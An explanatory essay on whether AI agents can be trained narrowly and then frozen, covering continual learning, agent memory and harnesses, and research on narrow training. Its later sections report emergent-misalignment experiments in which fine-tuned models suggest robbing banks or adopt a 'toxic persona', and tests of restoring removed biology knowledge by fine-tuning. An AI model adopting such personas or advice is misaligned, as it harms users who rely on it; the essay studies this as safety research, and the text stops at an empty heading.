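# Can a general AI agent be trained on narrow lessons and then frozen?

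## What it would mean to freeze a general agent

An AI agent is a software system that works towards a goal over many steps with little human supervision. It makes a plan, takes an action such as editing a file or opening a web page, and uses the result to choose its next action. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses much the same definition and includes adaptation in it, since an agent has to cope with uncertain outcomes. A general agent is one whose tasks nobody listed in advance, such as a coding assistant that repairs a payment form and later rewrites a database query. Most such systems run on a large language model, a neural network trained on very large amounts of text.

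These agents are useful because they adapt, but adapting also makes them hard to vouch for. One proposal is to make them predictable by ending their learning before release. Developers would first teach the agent a deliberately limited set of subjects or tasks. They would then fix its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, so that they can't change during use. Finally, they would test the agent and deploy the exact copy they had tested. Any later change would require building and testing a new version.

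Much of this is already ordinary practice. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), the Oxford researcher Fazl Barez summarizes the life of today's language models as a sequence: Train → Freeze → Evaluate → Deploy. A model doesn't learn while users are talking to it. The company may collect their feedback, train a new version on it, repeat the tests and swap the new version in, though Barez acknowledges that outsiders can see little of how often this happens. The proposal differs from current practice mainly in the training step, because developers train leading models on an enormous mixture of material from across the internet rather than a limited set of lessons.

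Freezing a model's weights keeps test results useful after release. If a government institute tests a model for dangerous abilities, its report applies to the model on sale until the next version comes out. If the model kept learning from its users, the report would describe a system that no longer existed. Fixed weights also prevent the public from retraining the product. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* (2026), an explainer from an AI news outlet, points out that if every piece of chat feedback changed the weights, hostile users could easily teach a model to be racist, and enough well-meaning users could wear away its original training. Limiting the lessons might also keep the agent bad at dangerous subjects it never studied. If Eric Drexler is right that learning is separate from competence, an agent with these limits could still be competent.

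Freezing an agent has drawbacks, which Barez illustrates with an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot. If its training ended in January, CodeBot has no information about a software library released in March. It can't pick up a team's conventions, and it will make the same mistake in the same codebase after a hundred corrections. Customers want these problems fixed, which creates strong pressure to let agents keep learning.

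### The parts of an agent that can change

A neural network consists of simple computing units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit influences another. The weights start out random. During training, an algorithm repeatedly compares the network's output with the desired output and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference. Fine-tuning continues this process on a smaller, chosen set of data. For example, a developer might take a finished general model and train it further on radiology images. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a person or an automatic check gives the attempt a score, called a reward, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

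All of these methods change the same set of weights. When developers train a network on something new, they can overwrite weights that its earlier abilities depended on, and those abilities may collapse. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. They first saw it in toy networks more than 35 years ago, and Transformer reports that it still affects large language models. Barez points out that whatever a model learned about refusing harmful requests is stored in those same weights, unprotected, so a model that can forget its old skills can also forget its refusals. Freezing the weights protects both the skills and the refusals from being overwritten.

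A language model alone only turns input into output. It becomes an agent when developers wrap it in further software, called a harness. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, defines an agent as a model plus a harness, where the harness is everything except the model. According to *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), the harness determines, among other things, what input the model gets, which tools it may call, where the agent keeps its records and when it may stop. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes adding a harness as turning a "stateless text-completion engine" into a stateful agent. State here means whatever carries over from one moment to the next. Developers add a harness partly to provide state, which a thorough freeze would remove.

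Updates that outlast the moment can settle in five parts of a language-model agent:

- the weights;
- the context, meaning the text currently in front of the model, which can persist for as long as a session runs, or longer if a summary of it goes into the next session;
- memory banks, such as files of notes or a searchable record of past work;
- the scaffold, the program that calls the model and determines when it plans, when it splits a task into pieces and when it checks its work;
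- the tools, such as a web search or a function for running code, to which some agents can add tools that they have written themselves.

*SIA* (2026), a paper on self-improving agents, uses "scaffold" and "harness" interchangeably for the fixed code around the model. The narrower sense of "scaffold", which covers only the control program, makes it easier to see what can change while the weights stay fixed.

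Fixing the weights prevents change in one of the five places. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, uses θ for the model's weights and Σ for the system around them, including the prompt, memory and tools. An agent can improve itself by replacing Σ while θ stays the same. The survey distinguishes these replacements from temporary changes in working memory because each replacement affects every later run.

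### Four levels of adaptation

How much of a system counts as frozen depends on how long its adaptations last. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) sorts systems on that basis. A frozen system handles each query independently of earlier ones. An in-context system accumulates information during a session and loses it when the session ends. A storage-based system can write to an external store and read from it in later sessions. In a parameter-based system, experience after release changes the system's parameters. A single product can combine several of these types.

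The in-context level relies on in-context learning, in which a model adapts to its current input while its weights stay unchanged. A model given three invented product codes and their meanings can often work out what a fourth means. OpenAI's GPT-3 first demonstrated this in 2020, according to Transformer.

Pacchiardi and colleagues also put the scheme into symbols. Let *z* stand for the system's internal state, which may include earlier inputs and outputs, memories, weights and other settings. Let *x* stand for a new input. The system draws its output from a probability distribution written

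p(· | z, x)

where the dot stands for any output the system could produce and the bar means "given". After each turn an update rule works out a new *z* from the input, the output and whatever feedback the environment returned. Number the sessions *s* and the turns within a session *t*. A frozen system is then one for which

z(s,t) = z(0,0) for every s and t.

A frozen agent's state stays as it was at release, so the probability of each output depends only on the input *x*. For a given *x*, that probability is the same for every user on every day.

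Freezing a system fixes the probabilities of its answers, but it may still answer the same question differently on two occasions, because language models generate words partly at random. The weights are also only one component of *z*. If a developer fixes them but lets the memory grow, *z* still changes, and the distribution of outputs can change with it.

Taken strictly, the definition rules out almost any agent. An agent that runs a program, reads the error message and tries a different repair is using information from an earlier turn, which already puts it at the in-context level. A designer could get close to a frozen agent by treating a whole task as one query and wiping everything when the task ends. Each task would then begin from z(0,0), so testers and users would at least share a starting point. During a task that runs for hours, however, the agent could move far from that starting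 point.

### One correction, four outcomes

To see what the levels mean in practice, suppose that on Monday a developer tells CodeBot to install packages with pnpm instead of npm, another JavaScript package manager.

If CodeBot is frozen, it stays exactly as it was on the day of release. The instruction works only when it arrives in the same message as the request, so the developer has to repeat it every time.

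With in-context learning, CodeBot uses pnpm for the rest of Monday's session. When the developer opens a new session on Tuesday, CodeBot returns to its old habit. Claude Code, a real coding assistant made by the AI company Anthropic, starts from this level. Anthropic's documentation says that each session begins with a fresh context window, which holds all the information the assistant has to work with in that session.

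Claude Code goes further by storing information across sessions. People can write standing instructions in a file called CLAUDE.md, which the software loads at the start of every session. The assistant also writes its own notes, a feature Anthropic calls auto memory and leaves on by default in local sessions. These notes cover the user's preferences and corrections, the state of ongoing work and where to find outside information. One example in the documentation is a request to always use pnpm. The software loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the notes' index, whichever comes first, into each new conversation. A CodeBot built this way would probably use pnpm on Tuesday without a reminder. The model receives the notes as context, though, and nothing forces it to follow them. A colleague's CodeBot on another machine, with identical weights, would have no such note and might go on using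 npm, in which case two copies of the same tested model would behave differently.

At the parameter-based level, Monday's correction contributes to an update of CodeBot's weights. On Tuesday, CodeBot may lean towards pnpm with no note to explain why. If the developer's company pools its updates, the change reaches every customer, including those who prefer npm. After six months, Barez observes, the weights are no longer the ones the evaluators tested. He also stresses that such a change is much harder to reverse. A user can delete a stored note, but nobody has a reliable way to remove one unwanted lesson from a set of weights.

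The parameter-based level also covers changes to how a system's models are connected, which Pacchiardi and colleagues count among its parameters. An agent that rewrites its own architecture therefore belongs there even if the weights of its language model never change. The authors exclude new versions that a company releases and fine-tuning that a user orders, because these are deliberate acts rather than a system adapting by itself.

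### What people mean by "frozen"

Researchers disagree about which of these adaptations count as continual learning, roughly a lasting change in a deployed system caused by its own experience. In January 2026, Barez reserved the term for changes to the weights and excluded memory features as mere lookup. Later that year he co-wrote the paper with Pacchiardi and colleagues that applies the term to all three adaptive levels. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) takes a position in between. It holds that a fixed model reasoning over passing context is not a continual learner, because nothing in the system changes permanently, and that even information still in a long context may go unused, depending on where it appears. But it accepts that an external memory can carry lessons from one attempt to the next without changing the weights. The subtitle of *Learning on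 the Job* (2026) promises continual learning for "frozen-weights agents", which would be a contradiction under Barez's earlier usage but not under the later one.

The ambiguity of the word "frozen" matters more than the dispute over its correct use. A company can truthfully call its agent frozen because the weights are fixed, even while the agent's notes grow every day and change its behaviour. A buyer or regulator who takes "frozen" to mean z(s,t) = z(0,0) will be misled.

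So the case for the proposal depends on two empirical claims, and both must hold. The first is that developers can keep lessons narrow, even though every lesson goes into the same shared weights. If they can't, even an agent with no memory could leave training with habits that its lessons never mentioned. The second is that fixing the weights fixes the behaviour, even though the context, memory, scaffold and tools can all still change. An agent whose lessons did stay narrow could still acquire new habits from its own notes.

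## What theory says about agents that stop learning

### Competence without learning

The theoretical case for a frozen agent starts from the difference between learning to do something and being able to do it. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2019) observes that people use the word "intelligent" for both. They call a child intelligent because she learns quickly and an expert intelligent because she performs well. The two usually go together in humans, but Drexler imagines an expert who can no longer form long-term memories because of a drug or a neurological defect. She could still find brilliant solutions to problems, and people would still recognize her intelligence.

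AI systems routinely separate learning from competence, because each released version can be a "fixed, stable software object". Rewards shape an agent's behaviour during reinforcement learning, but the finished agent works without them. Developers improve the system by releasing new versions, and can pool the experience of many running copies to do so. Drexler restated the distinction in 2023, after large language models had arrived. The distinction matters for safety because, if competence required constant learning, every competent system would have to be changeable and therefore potentially unstable.

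The distinction leaves open how long competence lasts. The expert with no new memories would match her colleagues on the day she fell ill and lag well behind them ten years later. Drexler defines general intelligence as an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities, and he assigns that ability to the whole network of services that builds AI products, so no single product needs it. A frozen agent under this plan could be competent at many things, but someone would have to build a new version when it met a job its training hadn't prepared it for.

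### Problems whose best agents never stop learning

In standard reinforcement learning, an agent searches for a good policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation. Once it has mastered the board game Go, it can stop learning. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) describes problems where stopping is a mistake. Informally, a problem belongs to continual reinforcement learning "if the best agents never stop learning".

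To make this precise, they record everything that passes between an agent and its environment as a history, an alternating sequence of actions *a* and observations *o*:

h = a₀ o₁ a₁ o₂ …

An environment is a function that takes a history and the agent's next action and returns a probability for each possible observation. An agent is a function, λ, that takes a history and returns a probability for each possible action.

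Under these definitions, an agent that adjusts its weights after every observation is still a single unchanging function λ from histories to actions, because the adjustments depend on the history. So we can't tell from λ alone whether an agent learns.

Abel and colleagues recover the difference by comparing the agent with a chosen set of other agents, which they call a basis. A learning rule, σ, picks one member of the basis for each history, and the agent acts as that member would:

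λ(h) = σ(h)(h)

For a neural network, the basis might contain one agent for every possible setting of the weights, and σ might be the training algorithm that moves from one setting to the next. An agent counts as stopping if some possible history leads it to behave like a single member of the basis forever after, and as a continual learner if no possible history does.

Whether an agent has stopped learning depends on the basis used to describe it, and any agent in any environment provably has infinitely many possible bases. Suppose a CodeBot has fixed weights and a growing file of notes. If each member of the basis is a CodeBot with one particular set of notes, the real CodeBot moves to a new member whenever a fresh note changes its behaviour, and it may never stop learning. If the members are programs that already include note-taking, CodeBot is one of them, and it had stopped learning before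 its release. Both descriptions fit the same behaviour. Much of the disagreement over whether memory counts as continual learning is about which basis to use.

What counts as "best" also depends on which agents the designer has available and how the designer scores them. So deciding whether repairing payment forms is a problem of this kind requires claims about the world as well as the definition.

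### A world too big to finish learning

The Big World Hypothesis, which Javed and Sutton put forward in 2024, is that real environments are more complex than any agent within them can represent, as Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) summarize it in *Position*. If so, an agent that stops learning can perform worse than one that continues, even if nothing in the world changes. Suppose a delivery robot works in a city of fifty districts but has room in its memory for the map of only one. Even if the streets never change, it does best by replacing the map whenever it enters a new district. If its designers froze it with a single map, it would do well in that district and badly in the other forty-nine.

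Behdin and colleagues use the hypothesis to argue against what they call the train-then-fix paradigm. Their claim covers agents that can't reach the best possible policy but still receive a reward signal after release, such as whether a programmer accepted a suggestion. They argue that the best such agents keep learning, because the world can depart from the agent's training in four ways:

- **The agent's own actions.** A recommendation system that keeps promoting one kind of content changes what its users like, and then has to serve the users it helped to shape.
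- **Outside changes.** Seasons turn, hardware ages, markets shift and governments pass new rules.
- **Changing goals.** The people in charge may want something different from the agent, even if its surroundings stay the same.
- **Novelty.** The agent meets sequences of events that its training never contained. One dangerous form is the "black swan", a rare and very costly event that an agent may wrongly treat as impossible.

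*Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier review by Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues (2020), classifies such changes by their scope and by what drives them. The driver matters when testing a frozen agent, because a tester can collect examples of winter and summer demand in advance, but it's much harder to reproduce the changes the agent itself will cause once millions of people use it.

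An agent can finish learning some problems. Schaeffer and colleagues solved checkers in 2007, and Behdin and colleagues accept that the checkers program has nothing left to learn, since no further training could raise its win rate. Checkers also shows that a fixed policy can handle change. The program changes its own situation with every move, but it already has an answer for the positions that its moves lead to. A frozen agent has trouble when change puts it in a situation its policy doesn't cover.

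Many well-known systems have run on frozen policies without any such proof. AlphaGo used one to beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, and others have steered stratospheric balloons and controlled tokamaks, which are experimental fusion reactors. Behdin and colleagues attribute these successes to environments that were stable or easy to simulate, or to deployments that were too short or too local for conditions to change much.

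For longer deployments, the paper argues that retraining only delays the problem. That seems right, but sometimes a delay is enough. If a software library changes twice a year and the agent's developer releases a new frozen version every month, the agent won't stay out of date for long. Monthly releases would be of little use where conditions change by the hour, as they do for the ride-hailing company Lyft, one of the paper's case studies. The four kinds of change are a good reason to think that an agent doing open-ended work has to adapt, but they don't show whether it has to change its weights to do so.

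### How a fixed rule can learn

In a simple gambling problem, a player faces a machine with two arms. One arm pays 1 with probability 0.9 and the other pays 1 with probability 0.1, but the player doesn't know which is which.

A player with no memory can only guess. Whether it always pulls the left arm or flips a coin each time, it expects

½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.1 = 0.5

per pull. A strictly frozen agent is in this position, since its state after a hundred pulls is the same as before the first.

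Now let the player remember its last pull, and give it one rule that never changes: stay after a win, switch after a loss. If it's on the good arm, it stays there with probability 0.9. If it's on the bad arm, it moves to the good one with probability 0.9. Either way, it has a 0.9 chance of being on the good arm next time, so from the second pull onwards it expects

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

per pull.

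A player who keeps a running count does better still. The player adds one after a win on the left arm or a loss on the right, since both are evidence that the left arm is the good one, and subtracts one after the opposite results. The player then pulls left if the count is positive and right if it's negative. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, puts the odds that the left arm is the good one at 9ᵈ to 1 when the count is *d*. This player's expected reward is about 0.88 by the fourth pull and rises towards 0.9, the highest possible average.

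This player learns which arm is better, but its rule, which corresponds to the weights, stays the same and only the count changes. Training can produce such rules. In meta-learning, or learning to learn, developers train a network on many versions of a task, with the good arm sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right, and reward it for its total winnings in each game. The weights that score best make the network use the results of early pulls to choose later ones. Researchers have found that agents trained this way keep learning within each new game after their weights are fixed.

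A rule of this kind works only while the world keeps to a pattern that suits it. Suppose the good arm starts to change sides on every pull. The player that stays after a win now stays on an arm that has just turned bad. When it switches after a loss, it also lands on an arm that has just turned bad. Its chance of being on the good arm drops to 0.1, and its expected payout drops to

0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18

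per pull, far worse than guessing. If the good arm always paid and the bad arm never did, the player would soon lose every time. More experience doesn't help. The opposite rule, to switch after a win and stay after a loss, would restore the payout to 0.82, but the player has no way to adopt it.

The counting player has a different weakness. The memory that makes it nearly perfect in a stable game also makes it slow to adapt when the game changes. After a thousand pulls in a stable game, its count will have moved about 800 steps from zero. If the arms then swap places permanently, it needs roughly another thousand pulls to bring the count back, earning only 0.1 a pull until then. The player that remembers only its last pull recovers almost at once.

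A designer who expected alternating arms could have written a larger rule that tries several strategies and keeps whichever earns the most reward. The larger rule would also be fixed, and it would fail on a pattern that suited none of its strategies. Whether the player "changed its rule" or followed a larger one depends on the choice of basis, in Abel and colleagues' sense. In practice, the range of situations the fixed part can handle is what matters. The Big World Hypothesis gives some reason to expect that an agent in open-ended work will eventually face situations outside that range.

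### What broad competence requires an agent to know

An agent needs knowledge to handle a wide range of situations, which is a problem for the plan to keep its lessons narrow. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that any agent that performs well enough on a sufficiently varied set of tasks must have learned a world model, which estimates how likely each action is to lead from any given state of the environment to any other.

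The theorem applies to an environment with a finite number of states, at least two possible actions and a route from every state to every other. The agent sees the state in full, its policy involves no randomness, and the probabilities that govern the environment never change. Its goals are sequences of sub-goals, or choices between such sequences. In the paper's example, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. A goal's depth, *n*, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

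The agent doesn't have to be perfect. For every goal up to depth *n*, its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best chance that any policy could achieve, where δ is its permitted failure rate. If *n* is greater than 1, anyone who has the agent's policy can work out from it an estimate, P̂, of each true transition probability, P, with an error of no more than

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

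In the proof, one extracts this knowledge by giving the agent either-or goals. For example, one could ask it to make an action succeed either at most 30 times in 100 attempts or more than 30 times, and watch which alternative it pursues. A competent agent pursues the likelier one. Repeating the test with 31, 32 and so on shows where its choice flips, which gives roughly the success rate it acts on. This works without looking inside the agent, whatever its architecture or training.

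Longer tasks require more accurate knowledge. For an event with a true probability of 0.5 and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error could be as large as 0.24 at depth 11, so the agent might know very little. The limit falls to about 0.07 at depth 101 and about 0.02 at depth 1,001. The requirement is weaker for rare events. If an event has a probability of 0.01, the permitted error at depth 101 is about 0.015, which is larger than the probability itself. The agent could therefore treat the event as impossible and still meet the standard, which is dangerous when a rare event has severe consequences.

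Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent aims only at the next state, even a perfect policy contains no useful information about the transition probabilities. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out agents that do one-step jobs without a world model, but people don't want general agents for those jobs. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the main result to agents that see only part of their environment, to stochastic settings and to agents less general than the original proof required.

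An agent that handles long, varied tasks in an environment must therefore know how that environment works. It needn't know everything, though. An agent that is competent across a company's software might know no virology, because viruses aren't part of its environment. This is reassuring only if the environment has clear boundaries, which it doesn't when the agent has a web browser.

The theorem also concerns what an agent can predict, not what it tends to do. Drexler argues that developers can limit a system's tasks without limiting its knowledge of the world, and that broad knowledge improves a narrow service such as translation. On that view, giving an agent narrow jobs would do more to make it predictable than giving it narrow lessons.

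Freezing adds a further difficulty if the world changes. The theorem assumes that the world's probabilities are fixed, in which case a frozen agent's model stays accurate. In the changing world that Behdin and colleagues describe, the model would become outdated. Some of the theorem's goals also require a choice at the start, so the agent needs the relevant knowledge beforehand. If the developer has kept the lessons narrow but still wants wide competence, the agent will have to learn the rest after release.

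### New fields and ordinary jobs

A language model with fixed weights can gain new knowledge only through its context, which includes any notes and documents the harness loads there. Steven Byrnes, who writes about the safety of AI that would learn as brains do, thinks this falls far short of what people can do. In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026), he imagines sealing a "country of geniuses" in a datacentre for the equivalent of a century, then opening it to find entirely new sciences and schools of philosophy. He doubts that language models with fixed weights could produce anything similar, however much they could write down.

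Byrnes explains why with another thought experiment, in which developers train a model from scratch on data with all linear algebra removed. They then put linear algebra textbooks in its context and ask it to solve hard problems that go beyond the books. Byrnes predicts that it would fail. A language model generates text in small pieces called tokens, and for each token it passes its input through a fixed number of layers of computation. A reader must understand matrices before matrix multiplication, and matrix multiplication before eigenvectors. Byrnes argues that one pass has too few steps to work through ideas that build on each other in this way. The next pass uses the same weights, so the textbook is as unintelligible as before. A human student, by contrast, changes as she reads, and after a few weeks she understands a sentence that once baffled her.

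Byrnes accepts that fixed rules can learn. Citing work by von Oswald and colleagues, he agrees that learning in context can imitate a small number of weight updates. He also grants that an ideal imitator, able to consider every computable algorithm, could reproduce any learner from examples of its behaviour, though this would take unlimited computing power. A real network is limited to a much smaller set of algorithms, and he thinks none of them could reproduce, with fixed weights, what another learning system gains over millions of updates.

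A commenter on the post objects that the model can write down a partial insight, read it back and build on it, so a long chain of reasoning can go deeper than any single pass. Reinforcement learning could also teach the model to write explanations it can easily use. Byrnes replies that such notes are just a longer textbook, which the model must still read "with fresh eyes" for every new token. They ultimately disagree about whether any text could explain eigenvectors to such a model in one pass.

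Nobody has run the linear algebra experiment, as Byrnes acknowledges. He supports his prediction with signs that language models struggle in unusual private codebases and haven't given mathematicians useful new conceptual frameworks. Those observations describe the models of early 2026 and may soon be out of date. The essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* more cautiously suggests that learning in context probably recombines ideas a model already has, whereas changes to the weights could form new ones.

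Most jobs don't call for a new science. HunterJay (2026), in *Prosaic Continual Learning*, doesn't mention Byrnes but argues that well-managed notes could replace weight updates for most practical purposes. After each task, the model would write short memories for every later session to load, much as Claude Code does, and detailed documentation to consult when needed. Suppose the model can take in a million tokens at once and needs half of that space for the task in hand. If it does ten tasks a day and each adds 1,000 tokens of memories, the other half lasts

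500,000 ÷ (10 × 1,000) = 50 days.

By then the developer might have released a better model, which would take over the notes, compress them and continue. HunterJay made up these figures to show how much room there is, and points out that the space would last more than a year at 1,000 tokens a day.

The notes that models write for later runs are often poor today, which HunterJay attributes to the difficulty of writing them. A model has to work out what information a fresh copy would lack and guess how that copy will react to it. Some models bring up irrelevant memories in every conversation. HunterJay proposes, but hasn't tested, rewarding a model for how well later runs perform with its notes. These runs would include unrelated tasks as well as similar ones, so that the model also learns when to ignore its notes.

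HunterJay concedes that notes supply information, while real gains in intelligence require the next model. The system is also far from frozen, because its memories change every day and new weights arrive every couple of months. HunterJay observes that if the gap between versions shrank to an hour, the result would work just like continual learning through weight updates.

The two positions are compatible. Notes could be enough for answering a company's phones but not for founding a new branch of mathematics, and most of CodeBot's work is more like answering phones. But HunterJay assumes the model was trained on almost everything and so already understands the ideas its notes refer to. In the linear algebra experiment, developers instead leave a subject out of training, freeze the weights and rely on written material to fill the gap, much as they would with an agent trained on narrow lessons.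 If Byrnes is right about the outcome, the narrower an agent's lessons are, the more of its ordinary work will be as unfamiliar to it as a new science.

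## Experiments on whether narrow lessons stay narrow

A narrow lesson can fail to stay narrow in two ways. It can change how the model behaves on subjects its training never covered, or the model can later learn the subjects that developers left out, through further training or from text it reads. Researchers have studied both problems mainly by training language models on specially prepared data and then testing them.

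### Bad code and bad advice

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's language models, on 6,000 requests for Python code, each followed by a reply with a security flaw. The model went on to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. The researchers called this "emergent misalignment". An AI system is misaligned when its behaviour conflicts with what its developers or users want.

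At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect and tested whether it depended on code. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight other subjects, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, along with a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one for each question. They fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on these sets and asked each copy 44 questions that might draw out bad behaviour, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed an intention to harm or control people, or encouraged something illegal or unethical, but not if it only expressed a desire for more power.

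All the sets of wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned. When the researchers asked a copy trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, its first three suggestions were robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Copies trained on correct answers in the same subjects showed no such change, so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the misalignment. Subtly wrong answers did slightly more damage than obviously wrong ones, and they are harder to catch by skimming the data.

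Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, found the effect in four model families. They trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code with the same recipe. They then asked each copy eight open-ended questions, 30 times each, and had GPT-4o score the answers for alignment from 0 to 100.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
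|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

After the insecure-code training, none of the four models showed a statistically detectable drop in accuracy on a general knowledge test covering 57 subjects, so a developer who tested only the models' knowledge would have found nothing wrong.

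A large drop in an average score doesn't show how many answers are openly malicious. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) gives that share for three training runs on insecure code, each measured at two points. Between 1.75% and 5.25% of the answers were misaligned, compared with none from the untouched model. For four of the six measurements, the margin of error included zero, so a small test could easily miss the problem. One run on an "educational" version of the data, meant as a control, produced 6.25%, but its margin of error ran from under 1% to 12.5%, which is too wide to show whether the educational framing made any difference.

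These rates also depend heavily on the questions. Wang and colleagues chose questions likely to draw out bad behavior, and a coding agent may rarely meet similar ones. But an agent takes many more actions than a chatbot gives answers, so a habit that shows up once in fifty replies could still do damage over a month of work.

### Why a small lesson spreads

A language model's original training text comes from many kinds of people, including criminals and cranks. Wang and colleagues think that fine-tuning on bad advice makes the model write more like one of these characters. To test this, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into many separate features. Out of 2.1 million features, they took the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after the fine-tuning, and strengthened or weakened each one to see the effect.

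Ten features had strong effects, and the team called the most powerful one the "toxic persona" feature. When they strengthened it in the original GPT-4o, the model became misaligned without any bad training. When they weakened it in a misaligned copy, the misbehaviour subsided. The feature was active in every misaligned model they examined.

Another experiment supports the idea that the character was there before the narrow training. Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, for being wrong. It too became misaligned, and in its reasoning it sometimes took on a "bad boy" persona. This training gave the model no example answers, so there were no traces of malice in them for it to copy. A reward carries very little information, so it probably pointed the model towards something it had already learned.

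Costa and Vicente think that training on insecure code brings out an unpleasant character and also damages the model's ability to keep its characters distinct. They had models answer a questionnaire about moral values while playing 100 different people. After the training, the answers moved towards the two ends of the scale. GPT-4o gave one of the two most extreme ratings 19% of the time before training and 73% afterwards. The two explanations are compatible, and in both the problem lies in mechanisms that the model uses for every subject.

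It would help if training could teach a model to write insecure code without otherwise changing it. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for such a narrow solution by changing the learning schedule. They found no strong run that fitted the training data equally well and stayed better aligned elsewhere. They also found that the damage varied across questions, and that a model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning could predict how well it would score afterwards. Developers might therefore be able to predict which behaviour a lesson puts at risk.

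Repair looks easier than prevention. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code, and completely suppressed the misalignment by training it further on about 200 harmless examples. Harmless data from an unrelated subject also worked. Misalignment was sometimes detectable in the toxic persona feature before it appeared in answers to the test questions, so developers could monitor that feature during training. This is fairly encouraging for a frozen agent, because all of the repair can happen before release. However, the developer first has to ask questions that reveal the misalignment, and a weak test could miss any that remains after the repair.

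### Harmless lessons spread too

Even if a developer avoids the bad data that leads to emergent misalignment, good data can have side effects too. In Costa and Vicente's table, the two Qwen models lost 11 and 5 points after training on secure code. The questionnaire showed a larger change. Each model answered every question ten times as each character, and the researchers measured how closely the repeated answers agreed. Consistency fell by an average of 75% after insecure code and 60% after secure code, so most of the loss came from fine-tuning of any kind. The secure-code models' answers mostly varied by a single point on the scale, while the insecure-code models' answers more often changed substantially.

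Training on a few thousand examples of sound Python made a model's answers about morality less consistent. Developers have seen stranger effects in products. When OpenAI rewarded a "Nerdy" chat personality, the model began to mention goblins more often.

Some side effects are helpful. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a finding that including computer code in a model's original training data improves its reasoning in ordinary language. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-weight model only on programming problems from the practice site LeetCode, and it got slightly better at a separate arithmetic puzzle. This is a modest case of transfer, since the model had to write Python for both tasks.

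Even when training on one skill improves others, this makes it harder for a developer to choose an agent's abilities one by one. Leaving all code out of the training data to stop an agent from breaking into computers might also make it worse at reasoning about contracts.

### Leaving a subject out of training

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration between the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, is the most thorough experiment on omission. The researchers wanted a model that had never learned the biology most relevant to weapons, and they wanted to be able to publish its weights without others being able to train that knowledge back in.

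The team began with a list of technical terms that another language model had extracted from about 24,000 biology papers. A program searched the training data for documents containing at least two of these terms. The stronger of the team's two filters removed every match, which amounted to 8.42% of the documents in the main training phase and 9.36% in a shorter final phase. Under the weaker filter, a small classifier reviewed the matches in the final phase and kept about half of them. The team then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on filtered data and some on unfiltered data.

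The standard multiple-choice test in this area can overstate what a model knows, because always picking the longest of the four options gets 46% of the questions right. The team therefore dropped the questions that three other language models could answer from the options alone. They also used a version of the test in which the model never saw the options side by side. On this harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their results in other subjects did not decline overall.

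The gap also persisted when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of the missing kind of text, over 10,000 steps. Earlier safeguards, which developers apply after training, failed at least ten times sooner. One of these, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of a forbidden subject. It quickly stopped working even when the researchers fine-tuned on harmless Wikipedia text, whereas the same training did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

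The team acknowledges that 10,000 steps isn't many, since anyone able to run a hundred could run more. They think good data would be harder to get. An earlier group spent over $200,000 creating the datasets and tests the team used.

In one attempt, the researchers added documents full of deliberate biology errors to the final training phase, reasoning that false biology might protect a model even better than no biology. The false documents often raised the filtered models' test scores instead. The researchers suspect that text resembling biology, even when wrong, helped the models guess well, so training meant to keep them ignorant seems to have taught them something else.

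Filtering training data appears to work much better for facts than for tendencies. When other teams removed toxic text, the resulting models were sometimes easier to push into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues hypothesise that filtering can remove a precise scientific fact because few documents contain it. Rudeness or a willingness to help with a crime needs no precise knowledge, so they suggest a model can piece it together from almost anything. This fits emergent misalignment well, since models trained on car maintenance data gave advice about bank robbery even though the data contained none.

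### Bringing the subject back through the input

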